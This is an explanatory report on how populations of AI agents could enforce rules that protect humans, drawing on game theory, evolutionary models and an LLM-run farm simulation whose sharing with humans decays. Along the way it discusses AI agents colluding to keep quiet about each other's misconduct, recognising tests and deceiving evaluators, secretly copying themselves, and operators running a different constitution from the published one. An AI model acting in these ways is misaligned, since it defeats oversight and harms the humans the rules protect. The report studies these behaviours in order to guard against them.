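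"Efficient" here means efficient for the agents in the population, so the result does not support rules that protect outsiders, such as the farms' rule of sending beer to humans. Agents that could read one another's preferences might even use that ability to agree to drop such a rule, unless the agents that follow the rule use the same ability to exclude the others.

In most real cases, rule-breaking is partly visible. Suppose keepers recognise an opportunist some of the time, never mistake a keeper for one, and keep the promise with everyone they don't recognise as an opportunist. If nearly everyone is a keeper, opportunists cannot spread as long as keepers recognise more than two-thirds of them. This threshold rises to 80% when keepers are half the population and to about 95% when they are 10%, so it is easier to defend a rule that most agents already keep than to establish one.

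Moderate visibility is enough in this game, but even near-perfect visibility is not enough in the machine economy. This is because a company either keeps the testing promise or breaks it, while a machine can exceed its limit by any amount, and the smallest excesses are the hardest to see. This is an argument for agreed constraints that are clearly either kept or broken. "Run this test before release" leaves less room for small, hidden breaches than "test adequately".

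### Agents that read each other's code

Visibility is greatest when each agent can read the program that decides what the other will do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analysed a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's text. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, leaving that player with at most 0 instead of 1 in the testing example. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they play only once and no one enforces a contract.

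Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Code-reading therefore makes good agreements possible but does not guarantee them, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

Requiring an exact match is also fragile, since an extra space in one program would end cooperation. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The small chance of cooperating immediately keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

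Another approach uses proofs. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of logic implies that two copies will cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) put DupocBot in a population with seven other programs and applied the replicator equation. Every simulated population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. In most of them, DupocBot coexisted with programs that always cooperate, which defectors could exploit if DupocBot became rare. When programs could see less of one another, cooperation generally declined.

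Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning, because they use mutual cooperation to represent collusion. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, an agreement to stay silent is cooperation between the two. Transparency between agents can help them break a rule together, just as it can help them keep one.

Language models can already read strategic code fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string. Newer models would probably do better. But the people who wrote these programs were not trying to mislead a reader,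 whereas a rule-breaker would be.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language-model agents write programs against one another, with instructions to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximise their score. They then applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the score-maximisers always won. All the agents could see their opponents' code from the previous round, so readable code did not by itself give cooperative agents the advantage.

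### Checking that an agent follows its constitution

The text that Tennenholtz's programs read is the text that runs, so it is a reliable guide to what a program will do. An agent's constitution is less reliable because it is only one input to a neural network, whose weights also affect what the agent does. The operator may publish one constitution and run another, or the agent may consult the published one and interpret it loosely. Chassang's farm economy leaves this problem aside by assuming that agents can see one another's constitutions and that these constitutions guide their behavior.

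Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does in any way without changing what the other player observes, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, as if neither could see anything. If an agent can break a rule while its published constitution stays the same, its partners gain no protection from reading the constitution.

Testing the agent helps only partly, because an agent that behaves well on every test can still behave differently on other inputs. As Duclaux and colleagues note, testing can deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real situation, and AI systems can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. Selection may also favour agents that deceive their evaluators.

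A better approach would be to check a random sample of the agent's real work, chosen after the work is done, so that the agent has no separate test to recognise. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the violations are. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random checks. If it breaks the rule in 0.1% of cases, it takes about 3,000 checks to reduce its chance of passing to 5%.

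Where possible, evidence of compliance should come from those the rule protects. If agents have promised to send beer to humans, the humans can count what arrives, and the agents' own reports matter less. This works poorly for rules against secret acts, such as an agent copying itself to an unauthorised server, because the victims may not notice. For these rules, inspectors would need independent records, such as logs from companies that rent out computers.

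Combining records helps inspectors detect small violations. In the noisy machine economy, one reading is almost no evidence of whether a machine made 1% too many copies. But if machines with the same software all did so, the average of 150 of their readings would be about three standard deviations too high. Inspectors could combine readings this way only if they knew which machines shared software, which is a further use for the lineage records that Rana and Singh proposed. They would also have to act on strong probability rather than certainty, because standard machines could produce the same average by chance.

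An agent's record of keeping a rule is weaker evidence when the stakes rise. An agent that has kept a rule in a thousand small trades may have had little to gain from breaking it, so the checks should include the cases where breaking it would benefit the agent most. A record also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the software they are running, and operators could use this to show that an agent's weights and constitution have not changed since the last check. An agent that rewrites its constitution after every round would need new evidence each time.

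## Enforcing a rule by refusing to deal with violators

Once a violation is detected, some agent still has to act to stop it, and acting usually means giving something up. A company that drops a cheating supplier has to find another one, and a state that imposes sanctions loses trade. Suppose 100 agents have agreed on a rule and one of them breaks it. If one other agent punishes the violator, and the violator then complies, the remaining 98 benefit as much as the punisher does without giving anything up. Agents that keep the rule but leave the punishing to others therefore do better than agents that do both. This is called the *second-order free-rider problem* because these agents benefit from others' enforcement of the rule, whereas first-order free riders break the rule and benefit because others keep it.

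Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that non-punishing cooperators can exploit. Punishing agents that fail to punish raises the same problem, because this is also a burden that agents have a reason to leave to others, and the problem repeats at every further level. Henrich and Boyd's solution relies on people's tendency to copy what most others do. Each further level of punishment is needed less often. If agents fail in their duty one time in 20, there is a violation to punish in 5% of cases, a failure to punish it in 0.25%, and a failure to punish that failure in about 0.01%. At some level the burden of punishing is so small that even a weak tendency to conform outweighs it. But conformity would also preserve a habit of ignoring violations if that habit were common.

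### Punishing those who do not punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the problem in 1986. In his first model, 20 agents repeatedly get the chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. Each agent inherits two traits, boldness in defecting and vengefulness in punishing, and agents with high scores leave more copies. Vengeful agents lose points on punishments that benefit everyone, so vengefulness tends to decline. Once it is low enough, bold agents do best and the rule collapses.

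The second model added a *metanorm*, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who sees a defection and does nothing. Here too, punishing a bystander lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the bystander's by 9. The rule took hold in all five of Axelrod's 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The rule was almost always in force after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed, partly because it had worked so well. When agents defect only if they are very unlikely to be seen, a bystander that fails to punish is also very unlikely to be seen. Lenient agents then lose nothing and can become common by chance. When defections resume, too few agents are willing to punish them.

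This explains why the rule, surprisingly, lasted in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10. More frequent defections kept exposing the lenient agents. A group of AI agents might get the same benefit with less harm by staging violations to check that its enforcers respond.

The metanorm also depends on two favorable assumptions. The first is that agents punish lenient bystanders as heavily as defectors. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the punisher's loss and the bystander's penalty to a tenth, which they considered more realistic, the rule collapsed quickly. The second is that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so an agent cannot punish defectors while ignoring lenient bystanders. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the rule could last if agents could follow it without sacrificing payoff to enforce it.

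### Competition between groups

Boyd and colleagues' 2003 model of human societies shows how punishment could survive even if agents that don't punish violators go unpunished themselves. An agent gives up the same amount by keeping a rule however many others keep it, but a punisher gives up less when there are fewer violators. Suppose each agent meets one other per round, and punishing a violator lowers the punisher's payoff by 1. If 30% of agents break the rule, a punisher loses 0.3 per round on average compared with an agent that keeps the rule without punishing. If 1% break it, the punisher loses only 0.01.

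Selection against punishers is therefore weak wherever they have succeeded, and a modest advantage for their group can outweigh it. In the model, groups with more cooperators tend to win conflicts with other groups and replace them. Punishers slowly become rarer within each group, but groups that lose their punishers, and then their cooperators, tend to disappear.

An experiment by Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, fits this account. People punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but did not punish cooperators more. This does not prove that competition between groups produced the habit of punishing. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that punishment can evolve without such competition. In their simulations, punishers can let some offences pass, and free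 riders can start cooperating after being punished. A punisher can then gain a useful partner, and the benefit may outweigh the loss from punishing.

It is unclear how well either explanation applies to AI agents. Competition between groups works best when groups stay different, but companies' agents can copy one another's instructions, which would make the groups more alike. Krasnow and colleagues' explanation requires violators to change their behaviour after punishment, whereas an agent with fixed behaviour would remain a violator until it was gone.

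### Punishment can protect harmful rules

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) analyses "moralists", agents that follow a rule and punish both violators and agents that fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, a population of moralists is evolutionarily stable, whether or not the rule benefits anyone.

Suppose a rule requires every agent to waste an hour a day, which lowers its payoff by 1, and the others impose a penalty of 5 on anyone who doesn't. An agent that stops wasting the hour gains 1 but loses 5. An agent that keeps wasting it but stops punishing violators also loses 5. Every agent might be better off without the rule, but none gains by being the first to abandon it. AI agents could use the same mechanism to enforce a promise to protect humans or never to report one another's misconduct.

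In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) tested these types with eight agents run by Meta's Llama 3 model. The agents ate in groups of four and split the bill, so an agent that ordered an expensive meal passed most of the extra cost to the others. Some agents were moralists, some punished only those who ordered expensive meals, and some ordered cheap meals but never punished. The rest ordered expensive meals until someone punished them. After each meal, agents could switch to the strategy of an agent with a higher payoff.

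In the two runs where the researchers let the model decide how much punishment cost, the agents that waited to be punished took over. In the other four, the researchers set the penalty at three or six times the punisher's cost, and the types that punish took over. These results agree with Boyd and Richerson's condition that punishment must be severe. They are weaker evidence on whether agents need to punish those who don't punish, because moralists and ordinary punishers earn the same once nobody orders an expensive meal. There were also only six runs of ten meals each, and the researchers had told each agent which strategy to follow.

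### Refusing to trade

Agents in Chassang's farm economy can refuse to trade with one another, but they cannot fine or attack one another. Each round, a farm first chooses a seed, which determines the size of its harvest. It then reads its trading partner's constitution and decides whether to trade. If either farm refuses, neither has any beer to send to humans or to invest in expansion.

In the mathematical version, every harvest is 1 and a sharing farm sends humans a fraction s of its beer. If s is 0.5 and a sharing farm refuses to trade with a selfish one, the selfish farm loses 1 unit of investment. The sharing farm loses only 0.5, because it would have sent the other half to humans. Refusing therefore also hurts the farm that punishes, which creates a second-order free-rider problem.

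A first-order enforcer sends half its beer to humans and refuses to trade with farms that don't. An altruist also sends half but trades with everyone. The table gives the fitness of each type, assuming s is 0.5.

| Enforcers | Altruists | Selfish farms | Enforcer's fitness | Altruist's fitness | Selfish farm's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
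| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

When enforcers are common, selfish farms find few partners and quickly disappear. But as long as mutations keep producing a few selfish farms, altruists do slightly better than enforcers, because altruists never lose a trade by refusing a partner. Once altruists are about half the population, selfish farms have enough partners to do better than either type, and from then on refusing to trade with them hurts enforcers more and more.

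Competition between groups preserves enforcement in Boyd and colleagues' model, but it cannot do so here because sharing with humans weakens the whole group. If two separate economies of 100 farms each competed for land, the economy of sharing farms would invest 50 units per round and the economy of selfish farms would invest 100.

Chassang compares trade refusal to climate clubs, which the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015. Members of a climate club limit their emissions and charge a tariff on imports from countries outside it, so joining can be cheaper than staying out. The tariff can persuade a government to join because governments anticipate costs. In Chassang's mathematical model, farms follow inherited rules and never respond to threats, so refusals work only by keeping selfish farms from expanding.

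Refusing to deal with violators works only if the violators need the agents that refuse them. Chassang notes that such a scheme would fail if production became heavily concentrated. A selfish farm that could grow both barley and hops would have no reason to care who refused to trade with it. The same would be true of an AI developer that had its own chip factories and power stations.

### Why a finite chain of rules unravels

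Chassang proves that no chain of further rules added to fix this problem is evolutionarily stable, however long it is. In such a chain, farms would refuse to trade with altruists because altruists trade with selfish farms, then refuse partners that lack this second rule, and so on.

The proof starts with the highest rule that any farm in the population follows. No farm checks whether its partners follow this rule, because a rule requiring that check would be higher still. Suppose a mutant drops the top rule but otherwise keeps its parent's constitution. Every farm that would trade with the parent will also trade with the mutant. The mutant accepts every partner its parent would accept, and perhaps others, and sends humans the same fraction of its beer, so its fitness is never lower than its parent's. The mutant's type therefore cannot lose ground to its parent's type, and the population cannot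 return to its earlier state.

If mutants without the top rule replace the farms that follow it, no farm checks whether others follow the next rule down, and the same argument then applies to that rule. Eventually no farm checks whether its partners share with humans. A farm that stops sharing then keeps all its partners and doubles its investment.

The lower stages of this process can take much longer to begin than the last. If every farm obeys the lower rules, a farm that drops the top rule never meets anyone that rule would have made it refuse. It earns as much as its parent, so its type can spread only by luck. Selection favours it only when there are violators that its parent would refuse. A long chain of rules might therefore last for some time, even though nothing restores a rule once farms begin to lose it.

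An all-selfish population, by contrast, is evolutionarily stable. A mutant that sends half its beer to humans invests half as much as its neighbours, and a mutant that refuses selfish partners gets hardly any beer. So a few farms that rediscover the original rule will not bring it back.

### Recursive enforcement

A recursive enforcer shares with humans and refuses to deal with any partner that is less strict than it is in any respect, including any partner that lacks this same rule. Because the rule also covers itself, a mutant has no top rule that it can safely drop. Dropping any rule would make the mutant less strict, so recursive enforcers would refuse to deal with it.

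Suppose a population of recursive enforcers contains a share ε of mutants. The enforcers refuse them all, so a mutant can trade only with other mutants. A mutant's fitness is therefore at most ε, even if it sends humans nothing. An enforcer meets another enforcer with probability 1 − ε and invests 1 − s of its beer, so its fitness is (1 − s)(1 − ε). Enforcers do better if

(1 − s)(1 − ε) > ε, which is the same as ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

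If s is 0.5 and 1% of the farms are mutants, an enforcer's fitness is 0.495 and a mutant's is at most 0.01, so the mutants soon die out. If 40% are selfish mutants, however, an enforcer's fitness is 0.3 and a selfish mutant's is 0.4, so the enforcers die out. The enforcers die out here whenever selfish mutants make up more than one third of the farms, and this threshold is lower for rules that reduce fitness more.

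| Share of beer sent to humans (s) | Largest share of mutants that enforcers can always repel |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% |

Recursive enforcement thus solves the second-order free-rider problem by punishing second-order free riders as harshly as selfish farms. Recursive enforcers refuse to trade even with an altruist that sends humans half its beer, so humans lose the beer from that trade although neither farm has broken the promise to share.

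Self-referring rules can also protect selfishness, as Boyd and Richerson's result would suggest, and they protect a selfish arrangement better than one that benefits outsiders. Farms that send nothing to humans and refuse every partner with different rules invest all their beer, so they can repel any group of mutants that makes up less than half of the population. Recursive enforcers that send humans half their beer are guaranteed to repel mutants only up to a third of the population.

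### The farms run by a language model

Chassang tested these predictions in a simulation with 100 farms. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna made every decision. The three treatments differed only in the constitution that all the farms had at the start. Chassang ran each treatment ten times, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

The altruists' constitution required them to send at least 50% of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. First-order enforcers also had to reject any partner that did not commit to sending at least 40%. Recursive enforcers had all of these rules, plus one requiring them to reject partners that did not restrict whom they traded with, or that did not require their own partners to be selective, "including a rule like this one".

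At the end of each round, 40 farms died and other farms won their places. Each farm also had a 25% chance per round that the model would rewrite one of the ten slots in its constitution from scratch, using only that round's events. The model then revised every constitution, with instructions to preserve existing principles and add new observations, such as which seeds gave the best harvest.

The rewriting would hit any given slot about once in 40 rounds. But a recursive enforcer depends on three principles, one about sharing and two about trade, and the rewriting would hit one of those about once in 13 rounds. With 100 farms, that means seven or eight potential mutants in the first round. Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to speed up evolution and reduce the computation the simulation needed.

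| Average per run | Altruists | First-order enforcers | Recursive enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer sent to humans (alignment share) | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% |
| Successful trades | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| Total beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 |
| Total beer sent to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 |
| Total beer invested in expansion | 14,645 | 12,376 | 9,562 |

First-order enforcement clearly helped, giving humans 44% more beer than altruism did. The evidence for adding the recursive rule is weaker. It raised the alignment share by five percentage points, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and did not significantly increase the amount humans received (p = 0.86). Recursive enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer, but the total was smaller because they turned down so many trades. If every farm had traded and followed the original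 rule of sending half its beer throughout, humans would have received about 8,600 units, and even the recursive enforcers delivered only two-fifths of that amount.

Chassang repeated the experiment with other language models, and enforcers consistently did better than altruists. With Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights are public, the alignment shares were 16.9%, 25.2% and 27.1%. The recursive rule helped less consistently. In one set of runs with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, recursive enforcers had an alignment share of 30.2%, compared with 22.1% for first-order enforcers. In another set, where only existing principles were rewritten and never empty slots, recursive enforcers did slightly worse, at 26.0% compared with 28.5%. Each set had only one run per treatment, so the differences may be due to chance. Chassang also warns that rewriting only existing principles may bias the comparison, because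 it puts less mutation pressure on longer constitutions than on short ones.

In the main experiment, sharing declined in all three populations. It fell fastest among the altruists and more gradually among the first-order enforcers, who eventually shared about as little as the altruists. The recursive enforcers kept sharing longest, but their sharing fell more steeply once selfish farms had become common enough. In the last 20 rounds, farms in all three treatments sent humans only about 6% of their beer on average.

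Few farms became purely selfish. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans or required some sharing, but the commitment had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by advice about growth and seeds. By the end, farms were sending humans very little but still refused a significant share of trades. Enforcement had partly outlasted the rule it was meant to protect, and these refusals now lost the farms beer without doing much for humans.

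The decay is consistent with the proof that recursive enforcers are evolutionarily stable, because the proof concerns a single small invasion of a very large population. The simulation had only 100 farms, and rewriting could produce new mutants every round, before selection had removed the previous ones. Once there are many mutants, recursive enforcers lose more trades by refusing them than the mutants lose by being refused. Chassang therefore analysed repeated mutation and designed pragmatic enforcers, which relax their rules when too few others follow them.

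## Why a stable rule can still collapse in the long run

Recursive enforcers are evolutionarily stable, but that guarantees recovery only from a single small invasion. It doesn't guarantee that they will persist when new mutants keep arriving and luck affects which farms survive.

Recursive enforcers that send half their beer to humans can outgrow selfish farms only while selfish farms make up less than a third of the population. An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the range of population mixes from which selection alone leads to that outcome, so the enforcers' basin covers a third of the full range and the selfish farms' basin covers the rest. Chance or a burst of mutations can push the population across the border between the basins in either direction, but an all-enforcer population starts only half as far from that border as an all-selfish one.

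### Counting mutations

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which mutations can occur in every period. Counting the mutations needed to tip the population from one state to the other illustrates its approach. Out of 30 farms, 11 enforcers would have to turn selfish at once to tip an all-enforcer population, while 21 selfish farms would have to become enforcers at once to tip an all-selfish one. If each farm has a 1% chance of mutating in a round, the first event is more than 10²⁰ times as likely as the second. As mutation becomes rarer, both events become less likely but the ratio between them grows, so the share of time the population spends as enforcers approaches zero.

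A state is *stochastically stable* if, in the long run, the population still spends a positive share of its time there when mutations are very rare but keep occurring. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), Young applies this idea to people who respond sensibly to what they know of past play but occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very unlikely, one convention typically prevails almost all the time, even if others would also survive a single mistake.

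Mailath and colleagues found that in games with two strategies and two stable outcomes, a large population ends up with the risk-dominant strategy, the one that does better against an even mix of both. Here that is the selfish strategy, because in an even mix a selfish farm invests 0.5 and an enforcer 0.25. Mailath and colleagues also found that if the worst possible payoff is the same for both strategies, the outcome that is better for the players prevails. The players here are the farms, and the worst payoff for either type is a refused trade. Farms invest more when all of them are selfish, so this result also favors the selfish outcome.

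### The chance that one mutant takes over

Luck can also help a single mutant's descendants spread even when selection works against them. The *fixation probability* is the chance that they take over the whole population. Chassang calculates it for the farm economy, building on 2006 work by Fudenberg and colleagues. At each step, one random farm dies and the farms compete for its plot.

Let k of the N farms be selfish, and let enforcers send humans a fraction s of their beer. A selfish farm trades only with other selfish farms, so it invests k/N on average. An enforcer invests (1 − s)(N − k)/N. For k to rise, an enforcer has to die and a selfish farm has to win its plot, which happens with a probability proportional to (N − k) × k². For k to fall, a selfish farm has to die and an enforcer has to win, with a probability proportional to k × (1 − s)(N − k)². Dividing one by the other gives

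chance that k falls / chance that k rises = (1 − s)(N − k)/k

With ten farms and s = 0.5, a lone selfish farm is 4.5 times as likely to disappear as to gain a second plot. Three selfish farms are still 1.17 times as likely to lose a plot as to gain one, but with four the ratio is 0.75, so selection favours selfish farms once there are four or more.

Call this ratio r₁ when k is 1, r₂ when k is 2, and so on. A standard formula gives the mutant's chance of taking over as

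1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…r₍N−1₎)

The product of the first j ratios is (1 − s)ʲ multiplied by the number of ways to choose j items from N − 1. By the binomial theorem, the terms add up to (2 − s)^(N−1). The two fixation probabilities are therefore

one selfish mutant among enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N−1)

one enforcer among selfish farms: ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1)

For ten farms and s = 0.5, a single selfish mutant takes over a group of enforcers with probability about 0.026, and a single enforcer takes over a selfish group with probability about 0.00005. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would take over one time in ten, so selection opposes both takeovers. Requiring selection to oppose takeover is a stricter test than evolutionary stability, and *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) shows that no population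 is large enough to make the stricter test generally unnecessary. The enforcers pass it but still lose in the long run, because a selfish mutant is 512 times as likely to take over as an enforcer is.

If mutations are rare enough, each invasion ends before the next begins, and the population is nearly always all of one type. Suppose mutation turns enforcers selfish as often as it does the reverse. The enforcers' long-run share of the time is then

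0.00005/(0.00005 + 0.026) ≈ 0.2%

By the definition above, 0.2% is still a positive share, but Chassang calls the enforcers unstable because their share shrinks towards zero as the population grows. A rule that takes less from the farms does better, but it also fails once the population is large enough. If enforcers send humans only 10% of their beer, they prevail 28% of the time among ten farms but about 0.003% of the time among 100. Large populations tend to produce such extreme results when mutation is rare. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) proves that in certain games with two or three strategies, the rate of cooperation approaches either 0 or 1 as the population grows.

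### How long the collapse would take

These shares are averages over unlimited time, and a population may take a very long time to approach them. The table gives the average number of selfish mutants that would have to arise, one at a time, before one took over a population of enforcers that send humans half their beer.

| Farms | Selfish mutants before a takeover | Enforcers' long-run share of the time |
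|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2,200 | 0.0002% |
| 50 | 430 million | 2 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 in 10³⁰ |

With 100 farms, each mutant has about 4 chances in 10¹⁸ of taking over. Even if a new mutant arose every second, and each invasion ended before the next one appeared, the enforcers would last almost nine billion years on average. A larger population makes the eventual outcome worse for the enforcers but postpones it. If mutation is really rare, a rule with 100 parties of roughly equal strength is safe for practical purposes, but a rule with five is not.

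*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) makes a similar point about the models of its time. When members of a large population meet at random, history largely determines how they behave. But if they deal only with a few neighbours, the wait for their behaviour to change can be short, however large the population. Suppose barley and hops farms alternate around a ring, and each trades only with the farms next door. Two adjacent selfish farms can trade with each other, so each completes half of its possible trades and invests 0.5 on average. The enforcer beside them also completes half of its trades but invests only 0.25. If vacant plots go to whichever nearby farms invest most, the selfish pair can spread around the ring without first being common in the whole population. AI agents that work mainly with a few regular partners may resemble this ring more than a market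 where everyone meets at random.

The 100 simulated farms did meet at random, but their sharing collapsed within 100 rounds. A lucky takeover by a single mutant cannot explain a collapse that fast. Chassang uses the calculation to help explain the collapse, and it does identify a weakness, the enforcers' small basin of attraction. But sharing must have collapsed so quickly largely because mutations were frequent and mostly weakened the rule.

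A simple calculation shows that selection can contain selfish farms only if the mutation rate is low enough. Suppose 40% of the farms die each round, as in the simulation, and a fixed fraction of the enforcers then permanently turn selfish. In a very large population, selection can contain the selfish farms if this fraction is below about 4%. At 2%, for example, they settle at between 5% and 6% of the population. In the simulation, random rewriting changed one of a recursive enforcer's three essential principles about 7.5% of the time. If every such rewrite produced a selfish farm, selfish farms would pass a third of the population in the ninth round, and selection would then favour them. Most mutants in the simulation only weakened the rule, which may be why the decline there was slower.

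The highest mutation rate that selection can offset depends on how fast selection works. If only 10% of the farms died each round, that rate would be only about 1%. A group of AI agents could therefore lose its rule either because its members rewrite themselves often or because it replaces drifted members slowly.

Frequent mutation does less harm if it also restores the rule. If farms became enforcers as often as they became selfish, mutation by itself would push the two types towards equal numbers. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* reports that mutation can promote cooperation in repeated games. Chassang considers equal rates optimistic, because there are more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Many models likewise assume that any strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and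 Traulsen, 2012) tested other plausible patterns in two models, one of which included punishment, and cooperation fell in both.

### Losing enforcement unnoticed

A population can also lose its rule without a large burst of mutations. Suppose that all 100 farms are first-order enforcers. While no selfish farms are present, altruists do as well as enforcers, so they become more or less common by chance, a process biologists call *neutral drift*. The chance that such a type grows from one farm to k farms before it dies out is 1/k, so a single altruist has a 1 in 50 chance of spreading to half of the farms. Selfish farms can then find enough partners to spread. This route is far more likely than a direct takeover by a selfish mutant, which has a probability of 4 in 10¹⁸.

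Chassang's formula leaves out this route because it covers only two types, enforcers and selfish farms. Without altruists, first-order and recursive enforcers behave identically, so the formula gives the same result for both. Recursive enforcers block this route by refusing to trade with altruists. But in a numerical check with 30 farms and all three types, both kinds of enforcer had only a small long-run share when mutation was rare.

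The same weakness appears when companies meet repeatedly. Suppose two companies face the testing promise from the prisoner's dilemma above for four rounds on average, without knowing which round will be the last. A company playing *tit-for-tat* keeps the promise in the first round and then copies what the other company did in the previous round. Two such companies earn 4 each. A company that always breaks the promise earns only 3 against a tit-for-tat company, all of it in the first round, so it cannot spread among them. But it earns 12 on average against a company that always keeps the promise. If a share c of the population always keeps the promise and the rest play tit-for-tat, the breaker earns 3 + 9c on average, which exceeds 4 when c is above one ninth. Longer relationships raise this threshold, but never above one third.

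Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, concluded that no strategy without a random element is evolutionarily stable. This cast doubt on Axelrod's influential argument that reciprocity is stable once established. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that if the game is likely enough to continue, some neutral mutant can always drift into a population at equilibrium and give a second mutant an advantage, however sophisticated the population's strategies are.

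In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) then looked for this pattern in simulations. They represented strategies as programs of unlimited length, which mutation could lengthen, shorten or rewire. Populations of 512 and 1,024 programs, all of which always defected at the start, moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

Recursive enforcers are evolutionarily stable, which seems to contradict this work. But farms can read one another's constitutions, whereas players in these repeated games see only what others do. A company that would never punish a violation looks exactly like one that would, until a violation occurs. If recursive enforcers had to judge partners by conduct alone, they could not exclude altruists that had never met a selfish farm.

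Occasional errors can reveal which agents enforce a rule. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* replies to Boyd and Lorberbaum that a strategy can be stable if players sometimes make mistakes. But the strategy must then be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, so a player must never gain by skipping a punishment. First-order enforcers fail this condition because a farm that refuses a selfish partner loses a trade that an altruist would have made. The staged violations suggested above for checking that enforcers respond would therefore help only if lenient agents lost something when caught.

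In the repeated games, drift can also restore cooperation. Among companies that always break their promises, a variant that would return a favour does no worse than the others, because no company offers it a favour to return. If this variant becomes common by chance, a company that offers cooperation first can spread. Drift cannot restore ordinary enforcement in an all-selfish farm economy, because farms that rediscover the rule immediately do worse than the selfish ones. For drift to help, the farms would need a form of the rule that doesn't put them at a disadvantage while few of them follow it.

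### Pragmatic enforcers

Chassang's pragmatic enforcers have such a rule. They behave like selfish farms when they are rare and like recursive enforcers when they are a large majority. Their behavior depends on where their share of the population falls relative to three thresholds.

- Below the enforcement threshold, which must be at least 50%, they trade with everyone. Above it, they trade only with one another.
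- Below the lower sharing threshold, they send humans nothing.
- From there to the upper sharing threshold, the fraction they send rises steadily to its full level, s.

The lower sharing threshold must be at least as high as the enforcement threshold and at least 1/(2 − s), which is two thirds when s is 0.5. Recursive enforcers need that same 1/(2 − s) share of the population to do as well as selfish farms, so pragmatic enforcers start sharing only when they can do so without doing worse than selfish farms.

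In one numerical check, Chassang sets the three thresholds at 50%, 85% and 95%, with s at 0.5. The table shows the resulting fitness of each type.

| Pragmatic share | Partners they accept | Beer sent to humans | Pragmatic fitness | Selfish fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | Pragmatic only | 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 80% | Pragmatic only | 0% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | Pragmatic only | 25% | 0.675 | 0.1 |
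| 99% | Pragmatic only | 50% | 0.495 | 0.01 |

Pragmatic enforcers are never at a disadvantage, so a pragmatic mutant among selfish farms is at least as likely to take over as a selfish mutant among pragmatic farms. If mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, then in the long run the population is all pragmatic at least half the time, and in that state humans receive their full share. Chassang proves this for populations of every size.

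Half is the guaranteed minimum, but with ten farms and the thresholds in the table, the same formulas imply that the population spends about 99% of its time in the all-pragmatic state, compared with 0.2% for ordinary enforcers. One pragmatic mutant has a 14% chance of taking over an all-selfish population, because its strategy can spread by drift to half the population without any disadvantage, and selection then favors it.

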